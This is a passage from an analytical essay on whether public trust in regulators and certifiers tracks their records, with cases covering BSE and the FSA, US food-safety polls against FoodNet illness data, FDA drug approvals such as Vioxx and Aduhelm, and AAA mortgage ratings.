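Even a strong correlation could have a cause other than the record. The reversal in Pew's figures after the change of president suggests that partisanship is one candidate. Norris raises the possibility that people decide whom to trust for reasons such as party loyalty and then judge performance to match. Researchers can check for this by running the comparison separately for each party's supporters. If Republicans and Democrats both expect more from A than from E, party loyalty can't easily explain that ranking, even if one party gives both overseers higher numbers.

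News coverage is more complicated, because most people learn about an overseer's record through it. Statistically controlling for coverage could therefore remove the effect that researchers want to detect. But coverage also varies for reasons unrelated to performance. If one regulator misses 5 violations a year and another misses 40, but newspapers have room for only four stories about each, the two will look equally bad to readers. Researchers should measure coverage separately and check whether it follows the record. If it doesn't, the public's failure to tell good overseers from bad ones is mostly due to the coverage.

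Trust can also affect an institution's performance, and mistrust may improve it. Olken found that people in ethnically diverse villages perceived more corruption, but less money was missing there. They trusted their neighbors less, and about 22% more of them attended the meetings where officials had to account for the money. Within the same village, people who thought the president was corrupt had 58% higher odds of attending one of these meetings. Olken's tentative explanation, which fits these findings, is that suspicious people watched the officials more closely, so the officials stole less.

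If that is right, comparing trust with the record at a single moment can make sensible people look cynical. People who expect corruption go to the meetings, and the engineers then find little missing because they went. Repeating surveys and back-checks over several years could help separate cause from effect. If a good record in one year predicts more trust in the next, the public is probably responding to performance. But if the record improves the year after trust is low, suspicious members of the public may be doing some of the overseeing themselves.

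## Food safety: public confidence and the record of inspectors

Food safety is one of the better subjects for comparing public trust with a track record, because pollsters have asked about it for decades and health departments count the people who get sick. It also includes a famous case of a government losing public trust over a technical risk.

### Mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s. At first nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. According to a speech in the British Parliament (Hansard, 2001), ministers knew by February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about human health but did not tell the public. Officials repeatedly said that beef was safe. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans, in whom it causes variant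 Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is also fatal.

In October 2000, an official inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips found that the government had not lied, because officials sincerely thought the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an overreaction. But the inquiry also concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake," and that people felt betrayed when the government reversed itself (Hansard, 2000).

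The inquiry also criticized Sir Donald Acheson, chief medical officer early in the crisis. The Telegraph reported that he considered beef safe only because slaughterhouses were removing the parts of the cow that might be infectious, and that he did not explain this. People who ate beef were therefore relying on slaughterhouse inspectors without knowing it. The Independent reported that some of the safety measures were badly implemented and poorly enforced. Officials' assurances would have been much the same whether or not slaughterhouses followed the rules, so trust based on them fails the causal test, even if the officials were sincere.

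People lost trust in 1996 because they found out how officials had handled their own doubts, which was a good reason to discount the next assurance. Here too, the loss of trust did not follow a sudden decline in performance, as the epidemic in cattle had peaked a few years earlier.

The government set up the Food Standards Agency (FSA) in response. Just Food reported that the FSA's chairman, Sir John Krebs, promised that vital information about food risks would never again be kept from the public. Trust in the FSA is fairly high. Food Safety News' *Polls Taken as Cyclospora Cases Passed 20,000 Show U.S. Food Safety Confidence* (2026) put it at 60–62% in early 2026 among people with some knowledge of the agency, about the same as when its monthly tracker began in 2023.

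These figures can't show whether trust recovered from BSE, or why. They begin 27 years after the announcement and concern a body that did not exist in 1996. The inquiry's statement that confidence suffered is a judgment about the public mood, so it doesn't provide a baseline. The cause of any recovery would also be hard to identify, because a new agency, a new policy of openness and the decline of the cattle epidemic all came within a few years of one another. To separate their effects, a pollster would have needed to ask about the agriculture ministry before the change, then about the FSA in its first weeks and every year after that. A jump in the first weeks would be credit for being new, since the agency had no record yet, while a slow rise would fit better with people learning from its conduct.

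### Relying on a regulator while doubting it

Researchers in Britain spent much of the following decade studying what trust in a risk regulator consists of. Lynn Frewer and colleagues had already studied sources of information about food risks in 1996. They found that people trusted sources they saw as accurate, knowledgeable and concerned with public welfare, though knowledge alone was not enough. People distrusted sources they saw as biased, as distorting the facts or as having been wrong before.

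Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, asked separate samples of people about government regulation of five risks, including genetically modified food. They used principal-component analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and found two groups. One was general trust, covering competence, care, fairness and openness. The other was skepticism about how the government makes and carries out its policies. The two were independent, so a person's general trust did little to predict their skepticism.

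Someone can therefore score high on both reliance and doubt. Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls (2007), in *Reliance and scepticism in risk managing institutions*, call this combination "critical trust." A diner might think that food inspectors are honest and capable, but that they are underfunded and warn restaurants before visiting. Walls, Pidgeon and colleagues (2004), in *Critical trust*, argue that a simple choice between trusting and not trusting misses such views, particularly when people know little about the regulator. Verhoest and colleagues similarly found that professionals could be both trusting and watchful.

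Some of the split may come from how the questionnaires are worded. Items about skepticism tend to be negative statements, such as a claim that the government distorts the facts, while items about trust tend to be positive. Some people agree with almost any statement, and their answers make the two groups of items look more separate even if trust and distrust are opposites. Surveys that word each idea both positively and negatively would show how large this effect is.

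Poortinga and Pidgeon also found that people saw the government in a surprisingly similar way across all five risks. They treat this as a finding about attitudes, but it also bears on whether the public can tell good management from bad. The government may have managed all five risks about equally well, in which case the public was right, or it may have managed some much better than others without the public noticing. Finding out which is true requires a measure of the government's performance, but research of this kind usually measures only what people believe about a regulator's competence, openness and past mistakes.

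### Confidence and illness in the United States

American data allow a rough version of the missing comparison. The polling company Gallup has asked since 1999 about confidence in the federal government to ensure food safety. The International Food Information Council (IFIC), which the food industry funds, has asked since 2012 about confidence in the food supply.

The best long record of illness comes from FoodNet, a network run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with two other federal agencies and ten state health departments. According to CDC's *About FoodNet*, officials regularly contact more than 700 laboratories and audit them to make sure every diagnosed infection gets reported. The network covers about 16% of the population. In *Effect of Diagnostic Test Type on Detection of Salmonella Infections*, Tierney, Louis and colleagues used its data to estimate *Salmonella*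 infections over 20 years. The table combines their estimates with poll results from Food Safety News and from Lotz's *Americans' trust in the food safety net is spoiling* (2026).

| Year | Confident in government (Gallup) | Confident in food supply (IFIC) | *Salmonella* infections per 100,000, all tests | Confirmed by culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 82% | – | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 2012 | – | 78% | – | – |
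| 2014 | – | – | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 68% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | – | 70% | – | – |
| 2024 | 57% | 62% | 15.6 | 12.7 |
| 2025 | 53% | 55% | – | – |
| 2026 | 47% | – | – | – |

Between 2004 and 2024, confidence in the government fell by 25 points. The measured rate of *Salmonella* infection rose by 18%, but the estimates are uncertain enough that Tierney and colleagues call it stable, and the rate of infections confirmed by culture fell by 4%. Laboratories used to diagnose *Salmonella* by growing it in a culture, but since 2013 many have switched to faster tests that detect its genes or proteins. These tests pick up milder cases that doctors would once have missed. Inspectors could therefore have prevented some severe infections without lowering the measured rate, because the new tests added mild ones to the total.

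Trends for other germs were mixed. Shah, Jervis and colleagues (2024), in *Reported Incidence of Infections Caused by Pathogens Transmitted Commonly Through Food*, compared infection rates in 2023 with the average for 2016–2018. Infections acquired in the US rose by 22% for *Campylobacter* and 25% for toxin-producing strains of *E. coli*. Infections with O157, the best-known of those strains, fell by 29%, but infections with unidentified strains rose by 79% and may include some O157. *Listeria* and *Salmonella* infections did not change substantially. Infection rates were above the federal targets for all four germs that have one, and the *Campylobacter* rate was almost twice its target.

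Public confidence and recorded illness do not clearly move together. Confidence fell a long way while recorded illness stayed flat or perhaps rose slightly. The data can't support much more than that, because the series share too few years for a meaningful correlation and none of the polls measured how much illness people expected.

Confidence seems to respond to dramatic events. Gallup's figure dropped from about eight in ten to seven in ten after a large *Salmonella* outbreak in 2007 and stayed there until 2019. Food Fix's *Most Americans lack confidence in government’s food safety oversight* links the later decline to incidents such as the infant formula crisis of 2022 and the lead in children's applesauce in 2023. But confidence was at 82% in July 2004, during a mad cow scare, so bad news does not always lower it.

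The events that people hear about can be a small part of the record. In summer 2026, lettuce from central Mexico carried the parasite *Cyclospora* to 21 states. The outbreak was the largest of its kind in American history, with nearly 13,000 reported illnesses, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *US officials declare an end to record-setting cyclospora outbreak* (2026). Lotz reported more than 500 hospitalizations and two deaths. Tierney and colleagues cite an estimate that ordinary *Salmonella* infections put 12,500 Americans in the hospital in 2019. It is reasonable to react more to the outbreak, because a surge on that scale suggests that some safeguard failed, while a steady rate of *Salmonella* gives people no new information. But if people base their trust on outbreaks, they will miss slow changes in illnesses that do far more harm.

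### Which party holds the White House

The recent fall in confidence is also heavily partisan. Food Safety News and Lotz reported these results from Gallup:

| Confident in the federal government to ensure food safety | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Democrats | 74% | 48% | 30% |
| All adults | 57% | 53% | 47% |

The calculation used earlier for AI regulation gives a loyalty effect of 32 points between 2024 and 2026, more than twice the effect for AI, and a general decline of 12 points. If loyalty were only a reaction to who won the election, though, most of the change should have come by July 2025, six months after the inauguration. Over the following year, Republicans gained another 8 points and Democrats lost another 18.

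Republican confidence therefore rose during a year with a record outbreak. This is hard to explain as a response to performance unless Republicans credited the government with ending the outbreak or were thinking of other parts of its food policy. Democrats had more to react to, including layoffs at the health agencies, but their largest drop in confidence came before the outbreak. Stevens (2026) noted in *Food safety fears are bipartisan. Trust in oversight isn’t* that voters in both parties feared recalls. Their disagreement is therefore more about the overseer than about the danger.

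Some of the decline may have nothing to do with food. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information fell from 26% in 2024 to 16% in 2026 for health care, and from 26% to 18% for inflation. Confidence in food oversight dropped by 10 points over the same two years. The answer options differ, so the points are not strictly comparable, but a broader loss of trust could account for most or all of the drop in confidence in food oversight.

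Confidence in the food itself followed a different pattern. Gallup found that 73% of adults thought grocery store food was safe in both 2024 and 2025, so the national figure did not change with the presidency. The fall to 65% in 2026 looks more like a response to the outbreak than to the change of president, although Lotz reported that Republicans became more confident in grocery food too. Some of the drop may be temporary, because Gallup ran its 2026 poll in September, soon after the outbreak, and the previous two in July.

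### Inspections that did not happen

Missing an inspection target by a wide margin is a warning sign, although meeting one proves little. In January 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA conducted about 900 foreign food inspections a year between 2018 and 2023, against an annual target of 19,200. ABC7 Los Angeles reported that the number of foreign inspections was still falling in 2026. Private auditors are not a reliable substitute, since some passed peanut and melon producers shortly before deadly outbreaks.

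The inspection shortfall already existed in 2019, when 68% of Americans had confidence in the government's food oversight, but few of them could have known about it. Those who were confident may have been thinking of inspectors in local meat plants, or of never having been sick from food. The shortfall looks relevant to the outbreak because the lettuce came from Mexico, but nobody has established how sewage got into the crop or whether a routine inspection would have caught it.

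Food Safety News reported that 89% of people in the Food and You 2 survey by Britain's Food Standards Agency were confident that the food they bought was safe, and 69% had confidence in the supply chain. Local councils do most of the inspecting, and the National Audit Office found in 2019 that English councils had completed most of the hygiene inspections due in 2017–18 but well under half of the checks on what food contains and how companies label it. The public's high confidence in safety is consistent with the hygiene figure, but it is little evidence that councils are doing the other checks, which include catching undeclared allergens.

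The flat trend in trust in the FSA since 2023 doesn't show whether that trust responds to changes in inspections. The tracker began after councils had postponed many inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it has no data from the period that would have shown most clearly whether people notice when inspections stop.

While American trust fell, trust in the European Union rose. In 2025, 70% of people there trusted their national authorities on food safety, up four points since 2022. The survey questions differ too much to rank countries, but the American decline is evidently not part of a general loss of trust in food regulators. Factors other than food safety can easily affect survey results like these. In 2023, 22% of Canadians favored American food imports over those from other countries, and 12% favored the other countries' imports. By 2025, 15% favored American imports and 23% favored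 the others, a change the surveying organization attributed mostly to trade tensions.

### Losing the record

On July 1, 2025, the CDC stopped requiring FoodNet's sites to report six of the eight germs they had been tracking, leaving only *Salmonella* and toxin-producing *E. coli* mandatory. Reporting became optional for *Campylobacter* and *Listeria*, although both have federal reduction targets, and for *Cyclospora*, a year before the outbreak.

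The CDC says that other systems now monitor the same infections and that scaling back foodborne illness surveillance lets staff concentrate on core work. Most of those other systems wait for states to send reports and don't look for cases. Newsmax's *CDC Scales Back Foodborne Illness Surveillance Programs* (2025) reports that internal talking points attributed the change to funding that had not kept pace with costs. Maryland said it would keep monitoring all eight germs, while Colorado warned that it might have to cut back.

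Carter (2026), in *Jon Ossoff rips RFK Jr. for scaling back of cyclosporiasis tracking program*, reported that Senator Jon Ossoff attacked the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., over the cut during the outbreak. The CDC responds that FoodNet was never meant to detect outbreaks and that the systems that do so have not changed. That is a reasonable reply about outbreak detection, but FoodNet was meant to measure trends, and the cut makes those measurements less reliable. Suppose ten sites each find 100 *Campylobacter* infections in a year. The next year, three of them stop searching and learn of only 70 each. The total drops from 1,000 to 910, and the government could report a 9% decline even though just as many people got sick.

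Case counts for the outbreak differed widely between state and federal sources. At the end of July 2026, the states' figures added up to more than 21,000 *Cyclospora* cases. A few days earlier, the CDC had reported 6,707 nationally and tied only 1,947 of them to the outbreak. Some of the gap came from delay and stricter definitions, and the federal count rose to nearly 20,000 laboratory-confirmed cases by September. A researcher who compared trust with the record in July would have reached a different conclusion depending on which total they used.

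Weaker surveillance does not immediately make food more dangerous, so an informed person had no reason to expect much more illness on July 2, 2025. That person did have reason to be less certain, because a later rise in *Campylobacter* would be harder to detect. A poll question about "confidence" does not separate expecting more illness from being less certain about it. Some of the Democrats who lost confidence may expect more food poisoning, while others may only think that they would no longer hear about it. Pollsters could ask about each separately. Researchers could also limit their comparisons to the states that still search for all eight germs, which would cover fewer people but keep the count consistent.

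## Medicines: confidence in drug regulators and what happens after approval

A drug regulator's record is easier to check than that of a food agency, which has to estimate how many people it failed to protect. Drug regulators have a dated list of every product they approved, so anyone can take the drugs approved in a given year and find out what happened to them.

Before approving a new drug in the United States, the FDA has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Once the drug is on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects. The FDA can respond by changing the label, adding a boxed warning (its most serious kind) or pushing for the drug's withdrawal. It also often orders more research. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that the FDA required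 at least one study for 97 of the 110 new drugs approved between 2009 and 2012.

The later evidence matters because trials are small and short. The Hospitalist reported that most of the trials behind approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. That could mean 3,000 cases among a million users. A six-month trial would also miss any danger that appears only in the second year of treatment.

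### Reputation as discipline and shield

In *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA's regulation of medicines, Carpenter (2010) argues that the agency's reputation has been the main source of its power and one of the main limits on it. The best-known episode came in the early 1960s, when an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Congress then gave the agency more power. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that the public finds the FDA's reputation compelling because people believe the agency has kept them safe and generally "gets it right."

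Companies are more willing to obey a regulator they think is competent, so the FDA has a strong reason to protect its reputation by avoiding embarrassing mistakes. But Carpenter also describes how that reputation helped the agency resist attempts to limit its authority, some of which presumably had merit. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the book, presents the history as one of regulators who entrenched and extended their own power.

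The discipline applies only to mistakes that people can see. Patients can usually name an approved drug that injured them, but those who die waiting for a good drug never learn which delay was responsible. An agency that cares about its reputation will therefore tend to worry more about approving bad drugs than about refusing good ones, regardless of which does more harm.

Carpenter also writes about the FDA's "conceptual power," its ability to shape how everyone else thinks about its subject. In *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, a former FDA staff member singles this out as Carpenter's central insight. This power complicates measurement because outsiders judging the FDA end up counting things that the FDA defines, such as boxed warnings.

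### One new drug in three

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) provides the most useful count. The study followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. It defined a safety event as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. HealthDay (2017) reported 123 events (3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications), which affected 32% of the drugs.

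The FDA's false-pass rate depends on which events count as failures. It was 1.4% (3 in 222) if only withdrawals count, and 32% if every event does. If a poll asked how many of 100 new drugs will "turn out to be unsafe" and the average answer was 10, the public would be too suspicious when only withdrawals count and far too trusting when every event does.

A later warning can mean that the monitoring system is working. If a drug damages the liver of 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, and the reviewers shouldn't be blamed for that. But if the danger was already visible in the company's application, the warning is a late correction of a bad decision. And if injury reports accumulated for five years before the FDA acted, the approval may have been fine and the monitoring poor. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to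 find out what the FDA knew on the day of approval and how long it took to act on the first good evidence of harm. The 32% figure doesn't separate them, and it would be lower if the FDA had ignored injury reports.

Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved close to the FDA's legal deadline for a decision had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs, which could mean that reviewers hurried through doubtful cases. Speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which were probably the easy cases, had fewer than half as many events as the rest.

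### Approving first and finding out later

Events were also 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with *accelerated approval*. The FDA grants this approval to a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that it thinks is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a trial to confirm the benefit.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* traced 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA had converted 33 to full approval, 11 had left the market, and 8 still had accelerated approval. Of the 44 settled cases, a quarter ended in withdrawal. Safety explains at most two of those withdrawals, and the rest usually happened because the follow-up trial failed or was never finished.

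The same study found that 79% of the drugs that earned full approval had a later safety action, compared with 55% of those withdrawn. This makes it harder to treat warnings as failures. The difference could be due to chance, but it may also arise because drugs that work stay in use longer, which gives doctors more time to discover side effects.

Being wrong about one drug in four may be acceptable when patients have a fatal cancer and few alternatives. Leaving a drug on the market after a trial fails to show that it works is harder to defend. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023. For those four years, the evidence no longer supported trusting the approval as a sign that the drug worked.

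### Vioxx

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In 2000 its manufacturer, Merck, gave the agency the results of a trial in which patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA added the finding to the label in 2002 and left Vioxx on sale. Merck itself withdrew the drug in September 2004, about four years after giving the FDA those results, when a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo confirmed the danger.

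The first polls after the withdrawal found little sign of anger. Ipsos (2004), polling for the Associated Press that December, found that 76% of adults were very or somewhat confident that the FDA could ensure prescription drugs were safe. Among people who had taken Vioxx or one of two similar painkillers in the past year, the figure was 71%. A third of those users had asked a doctor or pharmacist to reassess their prescriptions, so some of them were worried. In February 2005, the health research organization KFF found 77% confidence, reported in *Americans Value the Health Benefits of Prescription Drugs* (2005).

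Yet 27% of KFF's respondents said their confidence had fallen over the past few years, and only 8% said it had risen. Someone who goes from "very" to "somewhat" confident still counts as confident, so the total share of confident people can hide a loss. FDAnews' *Public Losing Confidence in FDA Oversight of Drug Safety* reported that 14% had a "great deal of confidence" in the FDA on drug safety in early 2005, compared with 21% in a similar Gallup poll the previous November. Patient and consumer groups paid for the 2005 poll, according to Drug Topics.

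The polling company Harris Interactive has the only series here that includes a poll result from before the withdrawal. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Receives High Marks* (2004) published that result in July 2004. Harris asked how good a job the FDA does at ensuring that new prescription drugs are safe and effective, and separately at getting innovative drugs to market quickly. The table combines figures from Pharma Manufacturing's *RATING THE FDA*, Drug Store News' *Survey shows lack of consumer confidence in FDA* (2008) and HealthDay's *U.S. Public Lacks Confidence in FDA* (2009).

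| Harris ratings of the FDA | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and efficacy: excellent or good | 56% | 36% | 45% | 35% | – |
| Safety and efficacy: fair or poor | 37% | 58% | 49% | 58% | 47% |
| Speed: excellent or good | 29% | 22% | 34% | – | – |

The safety rating fell by 20 points after Vioxx. The speed rating fell by 7, although Vioxx was not evidence that the FDA approved drugs too slowly. If a general loss of confidence in the agency lowered both ratings equally, about 13 points of the drop in the safety rating were specific to safety.

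Even those 13 points can't all be attributed to Vioxx, because antidepressants were also in the news for safety problems in the same period. HispanicAd's *The FDA's reputation with the General Public is under assault* (2006) reported that 82% of adults thought politics rather than medical science influenced the FDA's decisions. At the time, the agency was delaying a decision on over-the-counter emergency contraception.

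The later swings are hard to match to improvements at the FDA. The 2007 recovery came after the Senate had passed a bill to let the agency fine companies that skip follow-up studies, but before the bill became law. The 2008 drop followed the discovery of contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, from China. Humphrey Taylor, the chairman of the Harris Poll, told HealthDay that the ratings move as stories about drug problems break. Those stories were about real failures, so the ratings were responsive in a sense. But half of the earlier fall had reversed by 2007, which is quick if people were revising their view of how well the agency catches dangerous drugs.

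### Opioid labels and Aduhelm

In 1995 the FDA approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin with a label suggesting that its slow release made it less prone to abuse. The manufacturer, Purdue, had no trial showing this. In 2001 the FDA removed the claim and added a boxed warning. By 2010, annual deaths involving prescription opioids were about four times as high as in 1999. In 2013 the FDA narrowed the labels of long-acting opioids and started demanding studies of long-term use. It used the results to require stronger warnings in 2025.

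The Harris ratings start three years after the 2001 change, so they can't be used to compare opinion before and after it. The limited polling available suggests that few people connected the epidemic with the FDA. Gaffney (2013), in *Public Warms to FDA in Recent Gallup Poll*, reported that 45% of Americans rated the agency's work excellent or good in 2013, up from 38% in 2009. Some of those respondents may have blamed Purdue or careless doctors, with good reason. But the FDA is responsible for an inaccurate label, and the harm from this one built up gradually, without a single event that newspapers could report as the regulator's failure.

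Biogen stopped both main trials of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm early because they seemed to be failing, but later argued that one showed a benefit at high doses. In November 2020, most of the FDA's outside advisers voted that the evidence was not enough to show the drug worked. On June 7, 2021, the agency granted accelerated approval anyway, because the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. Three advisers resigned in response. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 without finishing the follow-up trial.

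Confidence in the FDA barely changed after it approved Aduhelm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania has surveyed a panel of Americans since April 2021, and its full results show confidence in the FDA at 75% that April, 77% in a wave that began two days after the approval, and 76% by early September. But the question was about information on preventing and treating COVID-19. People could have been furious about Aduhelm and still given the same answer, so this is a very weak test. A better question would have been whether the FDA approves only drugs that work.

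### From the pandemic to 2026

Surveys disagree about whether the pandemic damaged trust in the FDA. The COVID States Project found that trust in the CDC to "do the right thing" about the virus fell by nearly 20 points before 2023, and that trust in the FDA followed a similar path, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Appendix Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health*. Annenberg's own figures hardly changed, but its surveys asked about trustworthy information and started a year later, when much of the decline may already have happened.

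Since 2023, Annenberg has asked people whether they are confident that each source gives the public trustworthy information about public health.

| Very or somewhat confident | September 2024 | February 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 73% | 67% | 59% |
| CDC | 72% | 67% | 61% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| Own doctor, nurse or other provider | 88% | 88% | 87% |

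The share of people who were very confident in the FDA fell from 23% to 11%. Trust in people's own doctors stayed level, so this isn't a general loss of faith in medicine. Gallup (2025) also found that the share who thought the FDA was doing an excellent or good job fell seven points in a year, to a record low.

Most of the early loss was among Democrats. Annenberg's figures show confidence in the FDA falling from 87% to 65% among Democrats between September 2024 and August 2025 and rising from 57% to 61% among Republicans, with independents counted under the party they lean toward. The calculation used for AI and food gives a loyalty effect of 13 points and a general decline of 9. KFF found a similar shift when it asked about vaccine information. Between 2023 and 2025, trust in the FDA fell from 86% to 67% among Democrats and rose from 42% to 52% among Republicans. KFF's president attributed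 the shift to partisan tribalism. By July 2026, the parties were nearly level, with 52% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans trusting the FDA for health information (KFF, 2026).

Annenberg's panel comes close to the ideal of interviewing the same people just before and just after a change of president. Confidence in the FDA had already dropped six points by the wave of January 30 to February 10, 2025, before the Senate confirmed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary. The timing suggests that people were responding out of party loyalty or anticipating what the new leaders would do. They could also have been judging conduct, since the survey question was about communication and the new administration had ordered the health agencies in its first days to pause most public communications.

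The other eight points came later, when there was more to judge. But trust in all three agencies in the table fell by nearly the same amount, though they do very different work. The NIH funds research and approves no drugs. If people had been reacting to the FDA's decisions about medicines, trust in the FDA should have diverged from trust in the other two, but the difference is only two or three points, within the surveys' margin of error. Most respondents were probably judging the people in charge of all three. In January 2026, KFF asked people who had heard about cuts to the recommended childhood vaccine schedule how this affected their trust in agencies "such as the FDA and CDC." 53% said they trusted the agencies less and 14% said they trusted them more, although it was the CDC that had announced the cuts.

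People make finer distinctions when pollsters ask about them. In February 2026, 67% were confident in career scientists at the CDC, NIH and FDA, and 43% in the agencies' leaders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (2026). In April, KFF found that 36% had at least some confidence in the FDA to act without interference from outside interests, with four in ten or fewer in each party. The gap between that figure and the 51% who trusted the FDA's health information in July suggests that many people doubt the agency's integrity more than its knowledge.

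Hardly any of these questions concern the FDA's main job with medicines. One exception is in a KFF poll reported in EMARKETER's *Consumers doubt federal agency oversight of prescription drugs and vaccines*. In that poll, 47% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were confident that federal health agencies could ensure the safety and effectiveness of prescription drugs. In 2005, a few months after Vioxx was withdrawn, 77% were confident in the FDA on drug safety. The two questions were worded differently, and "federal health agencies" covers more than the FDA, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

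The safety record shows no matching decline, but it is a poor guide to the last few years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a new drug had a 20% chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years, and that half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of introduction. The 32% found by Downing and colleagues also counts safety communications, so it can't be compared with the 20%. If half of boxed warnings take more than seven years, nobody will know how good the approvals of 2025 and 2026 were until the 2030s, so present trust can't be based on their safety record. People can reasonably respond to early signs, such as senior staff leaving or evidence of political pressure on reviewers, but whether those signs predict worse approvals is a guess for now.

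### What other overseers could copy

Several parts of this record depend more on rules than on anything special about medicines. An overseer can publish a dated list of everything it approved, so that outsiders can track every case, not only those that make the news. It can take reports of harm directly from users and keep old versions of its warnings, so that people can check what it said and when. It can also attach a deadline to a provisional approval. After Aduhelm, Congress allowed the FDA to require that the follow-up trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The list should also include refusals, but the FDA is a weak model for this because it began publishing its refusal letters in bulk only in 2025.

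Other parts need many similar cases. With 222 drugs, a rate of 32% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 39%. An overseer that had passed six products, two of which later needed a warning, would have an interval of about 4% to 78%. It also helps that a pill approved in 2001 was the same pill in 2017, and that doctors can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. Breast implants, which private certifiers assess in Europe, meet most of these conditions. The AI medical devices that the FDA authorizes meet fewer of them, because their software can change after authorization.

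A regulator of the most capable AI systems would lack large numbers of cases and stable products, and some possible harms would affect everyone at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Like the FDA with a single drug, it could still record on the day of approval what evidence is missing, who has to supply it and by when.

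## Certifiers that failed while they were still trusted

Researchers can use the FDA's list of approvals to check every new drug for later problems. Few certifiers publish anything comparable, so much of the evidence about their errors comes from official inquiries into disasters. Four cases are especially well documented: top credit ratings on American mortgage securities before 2008, the European safety mark on PIP breast implants, private audits of two American food producers, and the US government's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX.

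Pollsters seldom asked about these certifiers before they failed, so the best substitute for polling data is reliance, meaning who bought the certified product, which rules required the certificate and which foreign regulators accepted it. Reliance is an imperfect measure of trust because people also rely on certificates when the law gives them no choice.

### AAA mortgage securities

To make a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells the right to the repayments in slices, called tranches. Missed payments hit the bottom tranches first, so the top ones can be safe even if many of the loans are poor, as long as borrowers don't default in large numbers at once. Banks also made collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) by pooling tranches from many securities and slicing them again. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) judge how likely each tranche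 is to pay in full, and AAA is their highest grade. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reported that Moody's gave AAA ratings to more than half of the structured securities it rated.

Senator Carl Levin said in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that ordinary investors had trusted American rating agencies for a hundred years, and that pension funds, insurers and universities relied on them too. Few ordinary people bought mortgage tranches themselves, so most of their exposure came through these professionals. Some of the professionals' reliance was compulsory, because legal rules required some banks, pension funds and others to hold highly rated assets, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). But regulators seem to have believed the ratings too.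 Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs* quotes Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), admitting that many regulators, including her own agency, had wrongly assumed AAA securities would stay easy to sell.

Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of them had been AAA. A downgrade is a change of opinion, however, and the record of actual defaults is more mixed. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that S&P had put the chance of a AAA-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12%, and that about 28% of them did default, more than 200 times the predicted rate. Simpler mortgage securities did much better. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in 2018 that AAA residential mortgage securities issued before the crisis had lost an average of 2.3% by 2013, which is still a poor result for a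 grade that should mean almost no losses.

This case is unusual because the agencies announced the error themselves, but they did so late. According to the subcommittee, analysts at both firms knew that lending standards were slipping. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the companies were still issuing investment-grade ratings on more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs in the first two weeks of July 2007. On July 10, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds.

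Explanations for the rating agencies' failure differ. The subcommittee stressed that the agencies were paid by the firms whose securities they rated, and would have lost business by being accurate. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (Raiter, 2010) listed the SEC's lack of oversight first. Raiter had run S&P's mortgage rating group until 2005, so he had inside knowledge but also some reason to blame others.

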